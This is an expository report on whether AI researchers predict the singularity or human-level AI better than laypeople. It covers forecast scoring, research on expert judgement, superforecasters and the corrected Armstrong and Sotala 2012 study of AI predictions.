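# Do AI researchers foresee the singularity better than interested laypeople? Expertise and the accuracy of AI forecasts

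## What "closer" means and how a forecast is judged

The technological singularity is a hypothesised point at which machine intelligence passes human intelligence and change becomes too fast or too strange to foresee. Most writers expect that if it happens, artificial intelligence (AI) will cause it. People have predicted dates for it since the 1960s, and the people who build AI systems seem the natural ones to ask. Whether they predict better than an outsider who follows the subject depends on what "better" and "singularity" mean, and the meaning of "singularity" is less settled than the definition above suggests.

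### What people have meant by the singularity

I. J. Good, a British statistician, made the core argument in 1965, in an essay published as *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966). He imagined a machine that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this runaway process an "intelligence explosion". Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, quotes him as thinking it "more probable than not" that the machine would come within the twentieth century.

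Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, popularized the word "singularity". The mathematician John von Neumann had used it in the 1950s, but he seems to have meant ordinary technical progress, only faster. Vinge meant the creation of minds greater than human ones, whether through AI, computer networks, links between brains and computers, or biology. He wrote that beyond that point "our models must be discarded".

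Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, argues from long historical trends. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) describes his "law of accelerating returns", which holds that each stage of technology supplies the tools for the next, so progress grows exponentially. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people put more resources into it, and the growth rate also rises. When a method such as shrinking transistors reaches its limits, another replaces it.

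Sandberg counts nine meanings. One of them, the moment when growth starts to slow, is nearly the opposite of the popular idea. He finds three main groups: accelerating change, the intelligence explosion, and the prediction horizon, a point past which nobody can foresee anything. Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), a group that works on the risks of advanced AI, sorted the field the same way and pointed out that the strong versions contradict one another, particularly about forecasting. If technology follows smooth curves, a careful person can say roughly when AI will arrive and keep predicting past that date. If minds smarter than ours shape the future, we can't predict past their arrival. If those minds speed up their own improvement, progress no longer follows the old curve.

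Some of these singularities have no date. Suppose knowledge X grows at the rate gX^φ, where g is a constant and φ (phi) measures how strongly existing knowledge helps to produce more. If φ is 1, growth is exponential, so X doubles at regular intervals and no moment on the curve differs in kind from any other. Kurzweil's version, in which the growth rate itself rises, climbs faster but also stays finite at every date. In this model, X becomes infinite at a definite time only if φ is greater than 1. Sandberg notes that few people, if any, believe in literally infinite progress, though he thinks such a model may still fit growth for a while before it breaks down.

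### Why surveys ask about human-level AI

A survey designer who asks "When will the singularity happen?" therefore gets answers to several different questions. In a comment published in *A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept* (Brin, Broderick and colleagues, 2013), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered a case in which superintelligent machines arrive and progress becomes nearly vertical, but people can still foresee what follows. We could say that no singularity has happened, or that one has and Vinge was wrong about what it would be like. Bostrom thought the choice was purely verbal, but a bet on the singularity couldn't be settled without making it.

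Forecasts of human-level AI are easier to judge because an observer could test whether it has been achieved. The term means AI that does nearly all mental work as well as people do, and many researchers call it artificial general intelligence, or AGI. It would be a step toward both Good's machine and Vinge's. Exact definitions vary between surveys, so forecast dates from two surveys are comparable only where the definitions match.

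Substituting human-level AI for the singularity hides disagreement about what happens after human-level AI arrives. Max More, another of the commentators in that collection, had no doubt that human-level AI would come, but he doubted that much would follow quickly. He argued that people already have human-level intelligence and have not made themselves dramatically smarter with it, and that a very fast artificial mind would still have to wait for experiments to finish and for slower people and institutions to cooperate. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", while Vinge thought more intelligent machines would come "shortly thereafter". The two men could have given the same year for human-level AI in a survey and still disagreed about the singularity.

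### Three readings of "closer"

The claim that the singularity is closer for AI researchers than for laypeople most plainly means that researchers give earlier dates. Anyone can check that today by asking both groups for their timelines (forecasts of when a given level of AI will arrive) and comparing the answers.

The claim could also mean that researchers' forecasts are closer to the truth, which can be checked only by comparing them with what happens. If the typical researcher names 2040, the typical layperson names 2060, and human-level AI arrives in 2058, the layperson is closer. Researchers can also give early dates for reasons other than knowledge, since people who expect AI to succeed soon may be more likely to enter the field. Vinge himself repeats the writer Charles Platt's jab that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like his for thirty years.

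There is also a model of AI progress in which training would help forecasters. Sandberg formalizes a sketch by Yudkowsky in which machine intelligence rises linearly, as a + bt, but people judge it on a scale that barely registers differences below the human level. On that scale, apparent progress follows e^(a+bt), which stays nearly flat for a long time and then rises sharply. A specialist who measured the linear trend directly would see the rise years before the public did, though Sandberg doesn't draw this conclusion. The model also makes the strong assumption that intelligence is a single quantity. It is a reason to look for an expert advantage, but it isn't evidence that one exists.

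On a third reading, the singularity is the limit of foresight, so its distance depends on the observer. Alexander Chislenko, also in the collection by Brin and colleagues, preferred the term "Concept Horizon" because it implies an observer. He thought most people had already reached that point, because they had no working model of where technology was taking them. This reverses the claim, since the people who know least are closest to the singularity and researchers, who can see further ahead, will reach it later.

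Vinge (1998) softened his position in *Singularity*, an email reply to his critics, saying only that superhuman minds would bring progress "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances, which is a good deal weaker than unknowable. In another message he objected to the image of a horizon because he thought the change too large for it (he compared an embryo with the child it becomes), though he liked the suggestion that change is ongoing. The physicist Michael Nielsen offered a more usable idea in a comment, that to predict something is to give different probabilities to different futures. Foresight then comes in degrees, and a researcher could in principle put the same questions to each group at longer and longer range to find the distance at which their answers become no better than guesses. The existing evidence compares dates or scores forecasts of fairly near events, so it bears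 on the first two readings, while this one remains mostly a matter of argument.

### Who counts as a layperson

AI researchers are the domain experts here, meaning people with professional knowledge of the subject of the forecast. The outsiders are harder to pin down, because "layperson" covers at least three kinds of people:

- The general public: survey respondents whom a pollster picks without regard to what they know about AI.
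- Interested laypeople, who follow AI closely but do not work in it.
- Superforecasters, who have top records in earlier forecasting tournaments. Most are not specialists in the subject at hand.

The meaning of "expert" also varies. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), an ongoing test of forecasts by people and AI systems, uses "expert forecasters" to mean superforecasters, so an AI researcher with no forecasting record would not qualify.

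Each comparison tests something different. Researchers and the general public differ in their knowledge of AI, their interest in it, and probably how used they are to thinking in probabilities, so a gap in accuracy between them does not show which difference matters. Comparing researchers with superforecasters tests knowledge of the subject against general forecasting skill. If the superforecasters are more accurate, it does not follow that the average layperson would also beat the researchers.

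Interested laypeople are central to the question, but they are the hardest group to study. No register lists them, and those who volunteer may be unusually hopeful or frightened. Many have also read the researchers' own forecasts, so any agreement between laypeople and researchers may partly reflect that reading. Some people don't fit neatly into any group. Vinge, for example, taught mathematics at a university, wrote novels and published a forecast that AI researchers still discuss.

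### Scoring a forecast

A forecast can be scored only at its resolution, when the outcome is known, and only if it was definite. "Within thirty years" fails this test if the forecaster repeats it every year, because the deadline keeps moving. With Platt's criticism in mind, Vinge gave calendar dates, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He did not give a probability, which would have let readers compare him with other forecasters on how sure they were as well as on whether they were right.

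The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability (from 0 to 1) and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over all the questions. A lower score is better.

Two hypothetical forecasters make the same four yes/no predictions, and three turn out right. One gives every prediction a 95% probability of being right, and the other gives every prediction 75%. The table also includes a third forecaster, who says 50% every time.

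| Stated probability | Score on a right pick | Score on a wrong pick | Average, three right out of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.2275 |
| 75% | 0.0625 | 0.5625 | 0.1875 |
| 50% | 0.2500 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 |

The first two people picked the same answers, so judging by their picks alone, they know the same amount. They differ in calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often such events happen. Both were right three times out of four, which matches the 75% that one of them stated. The more confident person scores worse because the scoring penalizes even a single miss at 95% heavily.

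In this example, a forecaster who states probability p gets an average score of 0.1875 + (p − 0.75)². The second term is the penalty for misjudging one's own reliability, and it is zero only when p = 0.75. This is why the Brier score rewards honesty, as Karger and colleagues note. A forecaster does best, on average, by stating what she believes.

A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still useless, for example by saying 50% to every question when half the answers are yes. Bad calibration can also cancel out the advantage of knowing more. An expert who picks correctly four times in five but claims 97% certainty each time has an average score of 0.1889, slightly worse than the 75% person in the table, who is right less often. If AI researchers lose a forecasting contest, they may have known less about AI, or they may have known more but been overconfident. Research on experts in other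 fields gives some reason to take the second possibility seriously.

Four questions are also far too few. If the questions are independent, a person whose picks are right three times in four on average will get all four right about 32% of the time, and the overconfident forecaster wins when that happens. Questions about AI are often not independent. When the field moves faster than people expected, the answers to dozens of them shift together, so a contest with fifty questions may contain far fewer than fifty independent tests.

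### Why nobody can score a date for the singularity yet

Good's forecast has resolved, because the twentieth century ended without an ultraintelligent machine. It can't be scored exactly, because "more probable than not" could mean anything from 51%, which would score 0.26, to near certainty, which would score close to 1. Half of Vinge's forecast has resolved, since no such event occurred before 2005, and the other half stays open until the end of 2030.

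A single date is a poor basis for scoring a forecast because it leaves out how certain the forecaster was. Someone who is fairly sure of 2040 and someone who puts 2040 in the middle of a very wide range would get the same score. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, reduced each prediction they collected to one "median AI" date before reporting that experts and non-experts predict alike. That finding rested partly on a spreadsheet error, but even without the error, using one date per person would have hidden differences in certainty.

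Probabilities attached to deadlines do better, but they can mislead if they are scored before the event happens. Suppose two people in 2020 gave their chances for human-level AI by 2025 and by 2040. The bold one said 20% and 90%, the doubter said 1% and 5%, and it then arrives in 2035. The doubter has the lower squared error on the first deadline, 0.0001 against 0.04, but the bold forecaster has the lower one on the second, 0.01 against 0.9025, and the lower total. Anyone who added up the scores in 2030 would have ranked the doubter first. Until the event happens, each deadline that passes favours whoever gave the lowest probability, so a person who says "never" gets the best score.

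Karger and colleagues score forecasts on questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites against the crowd's latest forecast until the question resolves, reasoning that crowds become more accurate as the resolution date approaches. The singularity may be decades away, so that reasoning doesn't yet apply to it, and scoring a predicted date against the crowd's would only measure agreement with the crowd.

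That leaves nearer-term questions, such as how well AI systems will do on a particular test by a given year, or how much companies will spend on computing. Vinge suggested some signs to watch for. He expected computer hardware to improve more slowly from the early 2000s if no singularity was coming, and automation to reach higher and higher levels of work if one was. Some nearer-term forecasts are still hard to score. At a 1992 workshop he describes, most participants thought computers were ten to forty years from matching the raw power of the brain, while a minority suspected that a single neuron does so much that machines might be ten orders of magnitude (ten billion times) short. Nobody can tell when that forecast has come true without agreeing on what a neuron does.

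Even where nearer questions resolve cleanly, using them to judge a date for the singularity assumes that people who forecast the next two years well will also forecast the next twenty well. If Kurzweil is right about smooth curves, that assumption is fairly safe, since both periods lie on the same curve. It is much less safe if Good is right about an intelligence explosion, because every forecast scored so far would come from before the explosion, and a person could predict each year's progress perfectly and still fail to foresee it. Vinge likewise wrote that the event that sets off the runaway would probably come as a surprise, "perhaps even to the researchers involved".

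## What research on experts in other fields found, 1980 to 2015

Psychologists and economists were checking experts' forecasts long before anyone scored a forecast about AI. Most of their findings were discouraging, which gave people a reason to doubt AI researchers' predicted dates before there was any evidence about AI researchers themselves. The findings come mainly from psychology, medicine, finance and politics, so it is unclear how far they apply to AI.

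### A little expertise, and then no more

J. Scott Armstrong, a forecasting researcher (not the Armstrong who co-wrote the 2012 study of AI predictions), argued in *The Seer-Sucker Theory* (Armstrong, 1980) that knowing a subject helps a forecaster only up to a low level, which most people can reach quickly. Beyond that level, he argued, accuracy stops rising and may even fall. He advised, "Don't hire the best expert, hire the cheapest expert." His argument covered only forecasts of change, and he allowed that experts may be useful for judging how things stand now.

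In one study he reviewed, Austin Grigg had people listen to ten-minute interviews with three clients and predict how each client would fill in three personality tests. Psychologists with doctorates did no better than trainees, though both groups beat undergraduates. In another, Alfred Cowles examined 255 editorials by a Wall Street Journal editor with a reputation for predicting the market well, and found 90 forecasts of a change, of which 45 were right.

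Armstrong found three studies in which experts did better, each time by a small margin, and two of them are closer to AI forecasting than most of his other evidence. In one, from 1950, 26 experts in the social and natural sciences forecast 123 events in their own fields, and expertise had a small but statistically significant correlation with accuracy. In the other, George Wise examined 1,556 predictions about social, technological, economic and political change, published in the United States between 1890 and 1940. People with experience in the relevant field seemed to do slightly better than outsiders. Armstrong argued that an advantage visible only in large samples doesn't help anyone decide whether to trust a particular expert. That is fair, but AI researchers as a group could still have a small edge.

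He also suggested that more expertise might hurt because the more expert people feel, the less they use evidence against their view. In one experiment he cited, people with a lot of expertise rejected valid evidence that they were wrong, while people with much less expertise used it to improve. He recommended averaging the forecasts of several experts who have no involvement in the situation, a condition that would exclude most people who build AI systems.

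### Knowing a lot and predicting badly

In *The process-performance paradox in expert judgment*, Camerer and Johnson (1991) tried to explain why experts who know so much predict so badly. They reviewed fields in which a person predicts an outcome from a set of observable facts, such as whether an offender will reoffend. According to Hambrick (1998), they concluded that training improves prediction in some of these fields but professional experience does not. For instance, full-time radiologists were no better than advanced medical students at detecting lesions in abnormal lungs. Simple statistical formulas were often more accurate than the experts.

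Part of the reason is how experts combine facts. A formula gives a fact the same weight in every case. Experts tend to use fewer facts than novices do, and they combine them through what Camerer and Johnson call configural rules, in which the meaning of one fact depends on another. An example is "Consider the applicant if both the grades and the test scores are good." Such rules are easy to apply and to turn into a story, but they are too flexible. Six facts make 15 different pairs, and an expert can usually find a pair that accounts for a surprising case. Predictions suffer when the expert applies that explanation to other cases.

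### Tetlock's study of political experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the largest of these tests and published it in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. He recruited 284 people whose work included commenting or advising on political and economic trends, and collected their forecasts for almost twenty years. WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game* puts the total at more than 82,000 predictions, while other accounts say about 28,000. The larger figure is about three times the smaller, and Tetlock typically asked for probabilities on three outcomes (no change, more of something, or less of it), so the two figures probably count the same forecasts differently.

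Tetlock asked people about their own specialities and about other subjects, and the specialists had no real advantage in their own fields. This is the source of the popular summary that experts are no better than laypeople, but the people who matched the specialists were mostly other professionals who read serious newspapers. Undergraduates did worse than both groups. As Collins puts it in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, experts are bad but others are worse. The professionals who matched the specialists resemble this report's interested laypeople much more than the general public. The pattern also fits Armstrong's claim that knowledge helps only up to a point.

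Simple rules, such as predicting that nothing will change or that the recent trend will continue, did better than the experts. A person can apply these rules without knowing anything else about the country. More complex statistical models did better still.

The experts were also too sure of themselves. Philip Tetlock called serious overconfidence the major finding of his book *Expert Political Judgment* in an interview with Knowledge at Wharton (*Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*).

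Thinking style predicted accuracy better than expertise did. Tetlock used the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's labels for two styles. Hedgehogs explain the world through one big idea, while foxes draw on many smaller ones and change their minds more easily. According to CXO Advisory, an investment research site that summarized the book, foxes were more accurate over both short and long periods, and both inside and outside their own fields. Hedgehogs did especially badly on long-range forecasts in their own fields. That is a reason to be wary when an AI specialist predicts a date decades away, at least if the specialist has a single theory of how AI will develop. Even the best foxes were much less accurate than formal statistical models.

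The choice of questions may have made the experts look worse than they are. In Econlib's *Tackling Tetlock* (2005), an economist who admired the book objected that Tetlock had left out questions that experts would find too easy. Specialists and outsiders may differ most on those questions. If so, the study shows that experts do poorly on matters that divide their field, but it is weak evidence about matters on which they agree. AI researchers are deeply divided over the date of human-level AI, so the study's finding may still apply to their forecasts of it.

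### Where experts do become skilled

Experts in some occupations perform very well. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that psychologists had reached opposite conclusions about expertise because they had studied different kinds of work. Those who studied clinical psychologists found poor judgement, and those who studied physicists found skill. He thought competence depends partly on the person and partly on whether the task is suitable. He listed astronomers, chess masters, test pilots and livestock judges as good performers, and stockbrokers, psychiatrists, court judges and intelligence analysts as poor ones. Nurses, physicians and auditors were on both lists.

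Seventeen years later two psychologists who had expected to disagree reached much the same view. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career showing that intuitive judgement goes wrong, and Gary Klein had studied fire commanders whose intuition was excellent. Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), concluded that reliable intuition develops only under two conditions:

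- The environment is regular enough to offer valid cues, meaning signs that really do go with the outcome.
- The person has had long practice, with feedback that is quick and clear.

A nurse in a neonatal ward can meet both conditions. Some nurses could tell that a baby was developing a serious infection before the blood tests came back positive, although at first they couldn't say how. A stock trader doesn't meet the first condition, because any public sign that a share will rise should already be reflected in its price. This view was close to a consensus by 2009, and Larrick and Feiler trace it to the 1990s in *Expertise in Decision Making*.

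Kahneman and Klein thought Tetlock's experts had failed because long-range political forecasting is impossible. If the three fertilized eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, they argue, the twentieth century would have gone very differently, and nobody could have known how. "Impossible" may be too strong, because simple rules and statistical models predicted better than the experts on Tetlock's questions, so there was some regularity to find. Kahneman and Klein also note that a formula can do better than chance in such settings by using weak cues consistently, which people find hard.

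They also warn against trusting an expert's confidence, which depends more on how coherent a story is than on how good the evidence is. Reputation is not a much better guide. Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, asked experts to predict how well they and their peers would answer sets of questions. The experts largely agreed about who was best, but their rankings were a poor guide to who did well.

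### How AI research measures up

Forecasts of benchmark scores within the next year or two need separate treatment from forecasts of the arrival of human-level AI. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems that researchers use to compare AI systems. The table compares both kinds of forecast with the two conditions above and some other features from Shanteau's list.

| Condition | Benchmark score within a year or two | Arrival of human-level AI |
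|---|---|---|
| Valid cues | Partly: scores often rise with computing power, but sometimes they jump | Unknown: there is no earlier case to learn from |
| Repeated practice | Yes: new results appear all the time | No: it can happen only once |
| Quick, clear feedback | Yes, for people who write their forecasts down | Almost none before the event |
| A subject that stays the same | No: methods and tests keep changing | No: ideas of what counts also change |
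| Experts agree on what they are looking at | Mostly: the score is a number | No: definitions differ |
| The problem splits into parts | Often | Only if people agree on what is still missing |

Benchmark forecasts do fairly well on this test, so researchers ought to have some advantage there, though it may be smaller than it looks. A researcher who runs an experiment soon learns whether the method worked, but she gets feedback on her forecasting only if she wrote down beforehand what score she expected. Kahneman and Klein use the term "fractionated expertise" for cases like this, where a professional is skilled at some parts of a job and not at others. Weather forecasters, for example, predict temperature better than hail. An AI researcher could likewise be very good at building systems but only average at predicting what other laboratories' systems will do next year.

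Forecasting human-level AI fails nearly all the conditions in the table. Someone who forecasts twenty years ahead will see perhaps two forecasts come due in a career, and each result will be open to argument. Kahneman and Klein say that professionals get feedback on long-term judgements that is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous", while their short-term successes keep up their confidence. AI researchers fit that description well. They get good news about their own work every few months but learn little from it about AI in 2050.

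Laypeople have had no practice either, so we should expect the two groups to be about equally bad at the long-range question. The conditions also apply only to intuition, and some forecasts rely on other methods, such as extending a line on a graph of past progress. That method works only if the trend continues, but it doesn't require years in a laboratory. If it is the best method available, an interested layperson can use it too.

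### What the Good Judgment Project added

Tetlock's next project had more hopeful results. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, paid five teams to compete to produce better geopolitical forecasts. *Does anyone make accurate geopolitical predictions*, a Good Authority article by members of one team, describes the contest. Tetlock ran that team, the Good Judgment Project, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers and others. Thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for events in world politics, most of which would be settled within months. The project won, and its 2014 paper on the first two years credits three measures that each improved accuracy.

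The training covered common biases and taught volunteers to start from how often similar events had happened before, and to average estimates when they had several. Volunteers in teams could share information and question one another's reasons. The project assigned people to these conditions at random, so it could compare trained volunteers with untrained ones, and team members with people working alone.

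After the first year, the project also selected the top 2% of forecasters, called them superforecasters, and put them together in elite teams. The project's 2015 paper reports that their scores did not fall back towards the average in either of the next two years, as would be expected if they had merely been lucky. But they had gained skilled teammates when they were selected, so their later scores reflect both their own ability and the help they got. The paper likewise describes superforecasters as partly discovered and partly created, and attributes their performance to their thinking skills, practice at the task, effort and surroundings.

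A fourth ingredient was better algorithms for combining forecasts, which Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) list beside better forecasters and psychological interventions. The project's best algorithm gave more weight to people with good records and then pushed the combined probability away from 50%, because each person usually has only part of the relevant information. Suppose two people start from even odds, see completely separate evidence, and each arrive at 70%. Each has odds of 7 to 3, so their combined evidence gives odds of 49 to 9, or about 84%. A plain average would give only 70% because it ignores that each person's evidence adds to the other's.

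The project asked short-range questions, so it did not overturn the earlier work on long-range forecasts. But Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that the new data suggested it was possible to spot and cultivate forecasting talent in ways earlier research had missed. Nobody scored superforecasters against domain experts on AI until the contest that began in 2022.

### Did superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30%?

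The project's most famous result is that superforecasters were 30% more accurate than intelligence analysts who could read classified information. If true, it would be striking evidence that general skill matters more than inside knowledge. Leech and Yagudin (2022) looked for the evidence behind it in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, written for the research consultancy Arb. They began by separating claims that people often confuse. Forecasters might beat the public, simple models, experts, or experts with secret information, and proving one of these claims does not prove the next.

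The nearest thing to a source is a 2015 study by Goldstein and colleagues. It compared the Good Judgment Project with the Intelligence Community Prediction Market, an internal market in which analysts traded on whether events would happen and the price served as the group's probability. The project's best method had an average Brier score of 0.15, against 0.23 for the analysts' market, which is about 35% lower. (The tournament used an older form of the score, which counts the error on both "yes" and "no", so a person who always said 50% would score 0.5.)

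Leech and Yagudin argue that much of this gap may come from the algorithm. The Good Judgment Project also ran a prediction market with roughly the same kind of volunteers, and it did only slightly better than the analysts' market. The gap therefore nearly disappears when the two markets are compared, which is the fair comparison. They think it plausible that the analysts would have caught up if someone had run their individual forecasts through the better algorithm. Nobody has shown this, but it explains the gap at least as well as superior skill does.

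In the comments, readers pointed out mistakes in the review. Oliver noted that it gave the number of questions as 193 when the study had 139. More seriously, the winning method drew on thousands of volunteers, only a small fraction of whom were superforecasters, so the study wasn't about superforecasters. Hatch, who runs the company that grew out of the project and so has an interest in the matter, agreed that most of the research in the review included no superforecasters. He added that the best results come from combining forecasters with experts. The correction removes the evidence for the 30% claim as people usually state it, but it also means that ordinary volunteers with a good algorithm scored better than professionals with access to secrets.

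The analysts were also not quite the domain experts that the claim requires, because the tournament's questions covered the whole world and an analyst who specialized in one region would have been an outsider on most of them. A classified market also has few traders, which makes its prices less reliable. Intelligence analysis was already on Shanteau's list of occupations where experienced people perform poorly.

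The market may still have produced the analysts' best forecasts. *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* compared it with 41 of the intelligence community's written reports, using probabilities that readers assigned to the reports' predictions, and found the market more accurate. The agencies nevertheless made negligible use of such forecasts in their reporting, according to Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022), who see them as a supplement to ordinary analysis.

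## The 2012 finding of no difference, and the error behind it

The claim that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30% lost most of its support when people looked for its source. The best-known comparison of experts and outsiders on AI also turned out to be flawed. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Kaj Sotala, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reported that experts and non-experts made much the same predictions about when human-level AI would arrive. Four years later Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, showed that they had compared the wrong groups.

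### How the study worked

Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had searched the literature for MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, and had collected 257 predictions about AI from 1950 onwards. Of these, 95 included a date for AI with roughly human abilities. The dates came in many forms, so Armstrong read through them and reduced each to a single year. Armstrong and Sotala list the rules he followed:

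- For a range of dates, he took the midpoint.
- For a year with a 50% chance attached, he took that year.
- For a collection of several experts' opinions, he took the median expert's date.
- For a date that referred only to something weaker or stronger than human-level AI, he took the date as it stood.

Some entries needed guesswork. "Within thirty years" could be a deadline or a range whose midpoint is fifteen years away. The notes to AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a later, cleaned-up version of the collection, give this example: predictions of AI "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" probably mean much the same thing, but taking the midpoint of the second puts them fifty years apart.

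Armstrong and Sotala also meant to mark each prediction as expert or non-expert. Experts were people in a relevant field, such as AI research or software development, and non-experts were journalists, writers and amateurs. They reported 62 expert predictions and 33 non-expert ones, and calculated how many years ahead each predicted date was.

Of the 62 expert predictions, 21 (34%) named a date 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39%). Bar charts of the two groups had almost the same shape. That shape also appeared in 15 predictions whose dates had already passed, most of them made before the "AI winter", a slump in the field in the 1980s and 1990s. The expert dates were widely scattered, often fifty years apart. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that no kind of predictor stood out and that there seemed to be no such thing as an expert on the timing of AI.

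Even with correct labels, this comparison would not have measured accuracy. The chart groups predictions by how many years ahead they looked, so a prediction made in 1970 for 1990 falls in the same bar as one made in 2010 for 2030. Armstrong and Sotala granted that the experts might still be more accurate, and took the matching shapes as a strong hint that both groups arrived at their dates through similar psychological processes. Elsewhere in the paper they wrote that expert and non-expert "performance" was indistinguishable, which matching bar charts cannot show.

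The comparison with failed predictions has another problem. A prediction made in 1970 could have failed by 2012 only if it named a date within 42 years, so the failed group had to consist of predictions with fairly short time horizons, regardless of how good the other predictions were.

In an online discussion of *How We're Predicting AI — or Failing to*, one reader suggested that the non-experts might be following the experts. Another participant replied that predictors very rarely cited each other. But people can borrow without citing. A commenter who had compiled forecasts of the 2012 election recalled that the forecasters all read one another's blogs, though nobody could have known this from the forecasts alone.

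### Why they expected experts to do badly

Armstrong and Sotala had expected this result. They found that only one of the conditions Shanteau, Kahneman and Klein associate with good expert judgement clearly favoured AI predictors, namely that people expect and tolerate some errors.

Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished grind from insight. Grind is progress that comes from steady work and money, and people predict it fairly well. Making a video game takes a lot of creative work, for example, but the announced release dates, though often optimistic, are rarely ridiculous. Insight is a new idea, and its timing is harder to predict. Mathematicians seldom guess when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis, even though they know exactly what they are trying to prove. Many people in the database had treated AI as pure grind, arguing that it would arrive once computers matched the brain in some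 quantity, such as operations per second. Armstrong and Sotala complained that these people often failed to show that no new insight was needed.

Their argument from disagreement is weaker. They reasoned that people trust experts because training gives experts insight, so if equally trained people reach opposite conclusions, the conclusions can't come from the training. But two doctors can disagree about a patient and both still know more than a passer-by. Since the predicted dates are spread over a century, many of the predictions must be wrong by decades, but *Accuracy of AI Predictions*, by AI Impacts, points out that they could still be informative when taken together.

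None of this makes laypeople a better source. Armstrong and Sotala thought a non-expert's prediction deserved only as much trust as the argument for it. They suggested judging such predictions without knowing who made them, or at least asking whether the argument would seem better or worse coming from Warren Buffett or the Archbishop of Canterbury.

### The column that Grace checked

Armstrong and Sotala had published their spreadsheet, which allowed someone else to find the mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the spreadsheet had no column for whether a person was an expert. It had eight columns for how the person had arrived at the prediction. One was "expert authority", and the others were for causal models, non-causal models, the outside view (reasoning from similar cases), philosophical arguments, non-expert authority, restatements and unclear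 cases.

Exactly 62 predictions had the label "expert authority" and 33 did not, matching the numbers of experts and non-experts in the 2012 paper. Grace could find no other column that might have held the distinction, and Sotala thought the authors must have used this one. The column recorded the method behind each prediction, but the authors had read it as showing whether the person who made the prediction was an expert.

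From the comments in the spreadsheet, Grace worked out that "expert authority" covered two different cases. Either an expert had relied on intuition without giving further reasons, or a non-expert had relied on what experts thought. The 2012 comparison therefore sorted people like this:

| Who made the prediction | Basis for it | Group in the 2012 comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | Intuition, with no further reasons | Expert |
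| Expert | A model or an argument | Non-expert |
| Non-expert | What experts thought | Expert |
| Non-expert | Anything else | Non-expert |

A journalist who passed on researchers' opinions counted as an expert, and a researcher who built a careful model counted as a non-expert. Brad Darrach, who had written about a robot for *Life* magazine in 1970, was in the expert group, while the AI researchers Marcus Hutter and Ben Goertzel were in the non-expert group. Rodney Brooks, Hans Moravec, Jürgen Schmidhuber, Ray Kurzweil and I. J. Good were in both groups because the database held several predictions from each.

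The repeated names account for only a little over 10% of the data, so they can't be the main reason the two groups looked alike. Grace had not checked everyone, but she counted about ten entries whose classification as expert or non-expert was obviously doubtful. Mislabelling on that scale would shrink a real difference without hiding it. Suppose a share *a* of the "expert" group are really non-experts, and a share *b* of the "non-expert" group are really experts. If the mislabelled people are typical of the group they belong in, the gap between the two average dates shrinks to (1 − *a* − *b*) times its true size. With five mislabelled predictions in each group, *a* is 5/62, *b* is 5/33, and about 77% of the gap remains. Mislabelling would have hidden a large difference only if it affected many more entries than the ten Grace counted. Nobody has established how many it affected, and Grace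 thought the labels matched expertise too loosely for us to learn much about experts from the result.

Armstrong and Sotala agreed that their finding rested on an error. AI Impacts had already called it doubtful by June 2015. Grace had hoped to classify the forecasters correctly and repeat the analysis, but she published without doing so, to keep people from relying on the result in the meantime.

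### What still stands

The error does not affect the results that don't depend on who counts as an expert. The predicted dates are as scattered as before, and 34 of the 95 predictions (36%) still cluster 16 to 25 years ahead. A popular explanation is that such a date is near enough to make the predictor's work seem relevant, but too far off to be proved wrong during the predictor's career. Armstrong and Sotala called the cluster only weak evidence that experts prefer such dates. Most of the predictions also come from a single period of about twenty years, so people may have been responding to the same state of the field.

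Armstrong and Sotala's rejection of the "Maes-Garreau law" holds up too. According to this supposed law, people predict that AI will arrive at about the end of their own lives, in time to save them from death. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of the predicted dates (22%) fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. AI Impacts later found almost no correlation (−0.017) between a predictor's age and the predicted number of years until AI.

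The theoretical case against expertise never depended on the spreadsheet, though it has lost what looked like its confirmation.

### The same predictions, regrouped

After the correction, Armstrong redid the comparison using four groups from AI Impacts: AGI researchers, who work specifically on human-level AI; other AI researchers; futurists; and everyone else. Grace published his percentages. Armstrong did not give the group sizes, but the last column shows the smallest plausible sizes that produce all his figures, including those for the groups combined.

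| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | Over 75 years ahead | Implied number of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 13 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 22 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 15 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 8 |
| All | 36% | 22% | 58 |

Armstrong saw AGI researchers and futurists as optimists and the "others" as pessimists, but he called the data "incredibly sparse". If the implied sizes are right, the 13% for "others" represents one prediction and the 50% for futurists represents four. The 54% for AGI researchers represents 7 of 13 predictions, and the 27% for other AI researchers represents 6 of 22. If these last two groups did not differ, chance would produce a gap at least that wide about one time in six, according to Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples.

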